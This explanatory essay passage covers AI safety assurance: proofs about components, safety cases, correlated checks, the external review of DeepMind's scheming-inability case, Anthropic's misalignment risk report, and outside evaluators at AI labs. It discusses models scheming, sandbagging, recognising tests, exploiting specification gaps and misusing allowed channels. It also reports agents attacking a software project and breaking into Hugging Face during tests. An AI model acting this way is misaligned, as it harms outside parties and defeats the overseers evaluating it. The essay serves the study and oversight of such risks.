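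In a simple example, the specification is that a chemical tank must never reach 90°C. In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 5 degrees a minute and outside conditions add at most 2. With the heater off, the tank loses at least 3 degrees a minute before any outside effects. An AI controls the heater, but once a minute a simple program checks the temperature and keeps the heater off if the tank is at 80°C or above.

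If the tank is below 80°C, it will be below 87°C a minute later, because it can gain at most 7 degrees. If it is between 80°C and 87°C, the heater is off and the temperature falls by at least 1 degree. So a tank that starts below 80°C always stays below 87°C, whatever the AI does, and we can prove this without knowing how the AI works.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees where a full proof isn't feasible, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time. They argue that testing can't replace such guarantees for very capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering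 later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But the comparison supports theory more than proof. Bridge engineers also rely on material tests and generous safety margins, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for gaps in its specification.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions against a world model and a specification.

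### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

The tank's specification doesn't restrict what the AI does below 90°C, so the AI could ruin every batch by keeping the tank cold and the proof would still hold. Adding a minimum temperature would fix this, but "never cause a person to be harmed" would need exact definitions of both harm and cause. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or requiring a system to satisfy several specifications at once. Several specifications help when they have different gaps, but if everyone who wrote them overlooked the same harm, the system could satisfy all of them and still cause it.

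A world model can also be wrong. If the tank's thermometer reads 10 degrees too low, the program will allow heating until the real temperature is 90°C, and the tank could then reach 97°C. The proof would still be valid, but only for a tank with a working thermometer. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model should allow for more than its makers expect, for example by including a range of sensor errors. But a model that allows for too much makes proof impossible. If outside conditions could add 6 degrees a minute, the tank could heat up even with the heater off, and no program that controls only the heater could guarantee a limit.

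For a physical process such as heating, scientists know enough to choose a sensible range. A world model for a chatbot would have to predict what millions of people do after reading its answers, and no theory comes close to that. Capable AI systems may also change the world in ways that make an accurate model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such changes and cite them as a reason not to rely on test results, but the changes are just as much of a problem for a world model written in advance.

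### Proofs about narrow components

A third objection is that nobody can prove much about a large network. One reply, drawn from the tank example, is to prove something about the simpler parts around the network instead. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows this because their guarantee covers the AI together with its other software and hardware.

AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how two security companies combined leading AI models with expert guidance to produce a machine-checked proof about an entire running Linux program. The proof covers the machine code that the processor executes, so a compiler bug can't undermine it, but it still depends on an accurate model of the processor. According to Lean's website, Amazon uses Lean to prove security properties of a model of Cedar,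 its language for access-control rules, then runs tests to check that the production code behaves the same way. Because this last step relies on testing, the proof doesn't fully cover the software customers use.

Con-leche suggests that AI-written, machine-checked software can also be fast. It needs about 31% fewer processor instructions than Lean's official kernel to check all of Mathlib. If more software came with proofs, reviewers who can't keep up with AI-written code could read the specification instead.

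Reviewers would have to read the specification carefully. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order, and a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification needs one more line requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. A large product's specification might be long enough to need its own review, as with the 5,600 lines of definitions in Axiom's theorem.

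Proofs are probably most worthwhile for the components that limit what an AI system can reach. Such a proof could have caught the configuration error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. "No traffic from this test can reach a public address" is a precise specification, and engineers can prove it for a given network configuration without understanding Claude. The proof would protect outsiders only if the real machines were configured as specified and the equipment behaved as assumed in the proof. It also wouldn't stop a model from misusing a channel that the specification allows, such as a report that a person reads and acts on.

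## How is mixed evidence turned into a safety decision, and who checks it?

A developer that has proved its test network is closed still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to use, and most of the evidence for that decision is much weaker than a proof. The developer may have benchmark scores, a red-team report, an interpretability audit with an unknown miss rate and a few weeks of monitored use by staff. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer must explain how the evidence supports the decision, which gives other people specific reasoning to challenge.

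### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to look for security holes in its software. The company claims that the agent won't damage anyone else's systems while doing this. It argues that the agent could cause such damage only over a network, and that the agent's machines have no connection to the outside. As evidence, the company has a machine-checked proof about the network settings and a test in which engineers tried and failed to reach the internet from those machines.

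A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the case might fail. For example, an engineer might change the settings after the proof, so the company can test the connection again before every run. A harder problem is that an employee might copy code from one of the agent's reports and run it on an ordinary computer. More evidence about the network wouldn't help, because the argument wrongly assumed that the network was the only way out. The company would have to add a claim about how staff handle reports and find evidence for it.

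In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use Assurance 2.0, a demanding method that aims for a safety case in which no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. If the case for a safety-critical system leaves some doubts, or "defeaters", unresolved, they expect someone to have assessed the remaining risk, told others about it and accepted it.

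### Checks that fail together

Safety cases often combine several checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If they fail independently, all three miss the same system only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a common cause defeats all three in 5% of cases, and in the other 95% they still miss 10% each, independently:

share that all three miss = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

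A difference that large can reverse a decision. Say a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous, and will release it only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The model passes all three checks, which never fail a safe model. The remaining risk is about 1 in 49,000 if the checks are independent, so the developer can release the model, but about 1 in 960 if they share the weakness, which is too high to release it.

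Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%. A much worse check that misses half of all dangerous systems but doesn't share this weakness would cut it to about 2.5%. Developers should therefore often prefer a mediocre check of a new kind to another good check of a kind they already have.

Evaluation awareness is an obvious candidate for a common cause, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in a propensity evaluation, a red-team exercise and a simulated deployment alike. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. Another, more mundane example of a common cause is using the same AI judge to score every test.

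Developers can test whether their checks share weaknesses by running them on the same set of deliberately planted flaws. If two checks each miss 20 of 200 flaws, and their misses are independent, about two flaws should get past both. If 12 get past both, the checks probably share a weakness, at least for the kinds of flaws that people know how to plant.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, meaning to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It then used test results to argue that Gemini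 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. This approach avoids the harder task of showing that the model has good aims.

This structure seems to allow for some error in judging each ability, but it also depends on the premise that a scheming model needs both. If DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. But if there is a 20% chance that the premise is false, the argument can't justify more than about 80% confidence, however badly the model does on the tests.

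Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026, after six reviewers had worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They concluded that DeepMind hadn't established the premise about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

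They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both disasters happened without stealth, when someone had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary controls failed.

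The strength of these examples depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind's paper doesn't define. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of it. Elsewhere, DeepMind describes severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", which neither example seems to fit. Both were also accidents, while a saboteur would have to get a harmful change past review on purpose. Still, the CrowdStrike outage weakens the premise, because passing off one harmful change as a mistake takes less skill than hiding a long-running plan.

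The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness. They didn't quantify these judgements because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, which could undermine the evidence about both abilities at once.

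The reviewers worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a deployment decision requires. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind may have a full hazard analysis that it didn't publish with the paper, so some of the gaps may be in the paper rather than in DeepMind's safety work.

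Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. This approach is good for finding defeaters but poor for reaching a balanced verdict. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and open-sourcing its tests, without which outsiders could not have reviewed the case this way.

One of the reviewers' concerns would apply even if every claim in the safety case were true. DeepMind has reason to keep improving its models' situational awareness because it makes AI products more useful, but the safety case may depend on the model lacking that ability. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

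### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a broader argument. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings uses eight claims, which in plain terms are:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, but that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
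4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is expected to do little harm.
5. Anthropic's protections are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the possible threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

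*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, says Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. The post says Anthropic also raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, after it disclosed that a safeguard had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

Claim 3 shows why shared weaknesses matter. Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each kind of evidence, and "very unlikely" overall. Combining the evidence this way is reasonable if the four kinds would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably came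 partly from similar alignment tests, so a model that recognises tests could weaken at least these two kinds of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI reviewer may catch errors of reasoning, but it can offer little independent reassurance about its own model family.

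In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

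The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

### METR's assessment of faster progress

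A safety case that depends on limited capabilities lasts only until the models improve. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If the abilities needed for covert harm grow at the same pace, a case that would once have held for a year might now hold for six months.

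On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration and found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about the July models.

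METR (2026) had also judged the conclusion separately from the argument in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

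In November, outsiders had much less to examine, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, share its main conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts might well have read that evidence differently.

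Redactions aren't always so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Under the terms, which Sizov (2026) quotes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.

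OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
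| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

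Apollo's task is to assess whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether the models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The rule about conversations could limit that work, because an employee may know about a problem that was never documented. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

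METR's assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

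Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from the job. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

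Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. According to METR's website, AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Every outside evaluator needs access from the company it is evaluating, but METR also uses these resources for its wider research, so a falling-out with a company could disrupt that research as well as an assessment.

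METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and "far from adequate" in October, which is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But those criticisms don't resolve Gyges's objection about authority, because METR could publish them without being able to make Anthropic act on them. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

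### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it doesn't publish all its safety evidence mainly because some could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions in November as aimed at information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason is partly about safety, since publishing how one company sped up its research might speed up the whole industry. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without seeing the evidence.

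Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from developers. If those questions got into a model's training data, a high score would show little about the model's ability. Giving either side everything the other has could therefore damage the evaluation.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a one-line verdict. Cotra accepts that full transparency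 isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

When evidence has to stay private, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A developer could also have a second evaluator examine the same material before seeing the first one's conclusions. Agreement between the two would be stronger evidence if they had different methods and professional backgrounds, since people with similar training may make the same mistakes.

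### Whether findings lead to action

More access doesn't guarantee better evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator who has a company laptop but can't measure a miss rate has much the same problem as the company's own staff. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

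Good evidence may also fail to change what a company does. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 evaluation reports. Researchers judged that 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

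The true share of ignored findings is probably lower, because the researchers counted a response only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They would have missed any unannounced fixes. Companies may have good reasons not to publicize a weakness they have just fixed, but outsiders can't verify a fix they don't know about or learn which kinds of evidence persuade a developer to act.

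Of the 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, 40 had some documented effect on public policy, but only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center suggests borrowing from the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where formal procedures cover how companies respond to a problem and how someone verifies the fix. An AI developer might have to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, then let the evaluator test the system again.

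### Standards and legal powers

Two voluntary schemes are meant to make the quality of outside checks easier to judge. One of them, AEF-1, sets conditions on independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can meet all of these conditions and still run a poor test, so AEF-1 is most useful for identifying reviews that never had a fair chance of finding anything.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. METR's October review, based on a single document that Anthropic wrote, would presumably rank near the bottom. A regulator could use the levels to demand more assurance as the possible harm increases, but reaching the top level would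 require methods for detecting deception that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

Unlike METR, which needs an invitation, the European Commission can compel companies to cooperate. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access, including to source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

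The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, needs people who can interpret the information it obtains, and METR provides it with technical assistance. That makes sense because few organisations have the expertise, but the regulator and the companies may end up relying on the same evaluator and missing the same problems. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means in practice.

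The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Mythos 5's attack on a software project and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face both happened during tests. The Commission's power to investigate such incidents may depend on whether the model was already on the market, and on whether the exemption still applies once a test has harmed someone outside the company.
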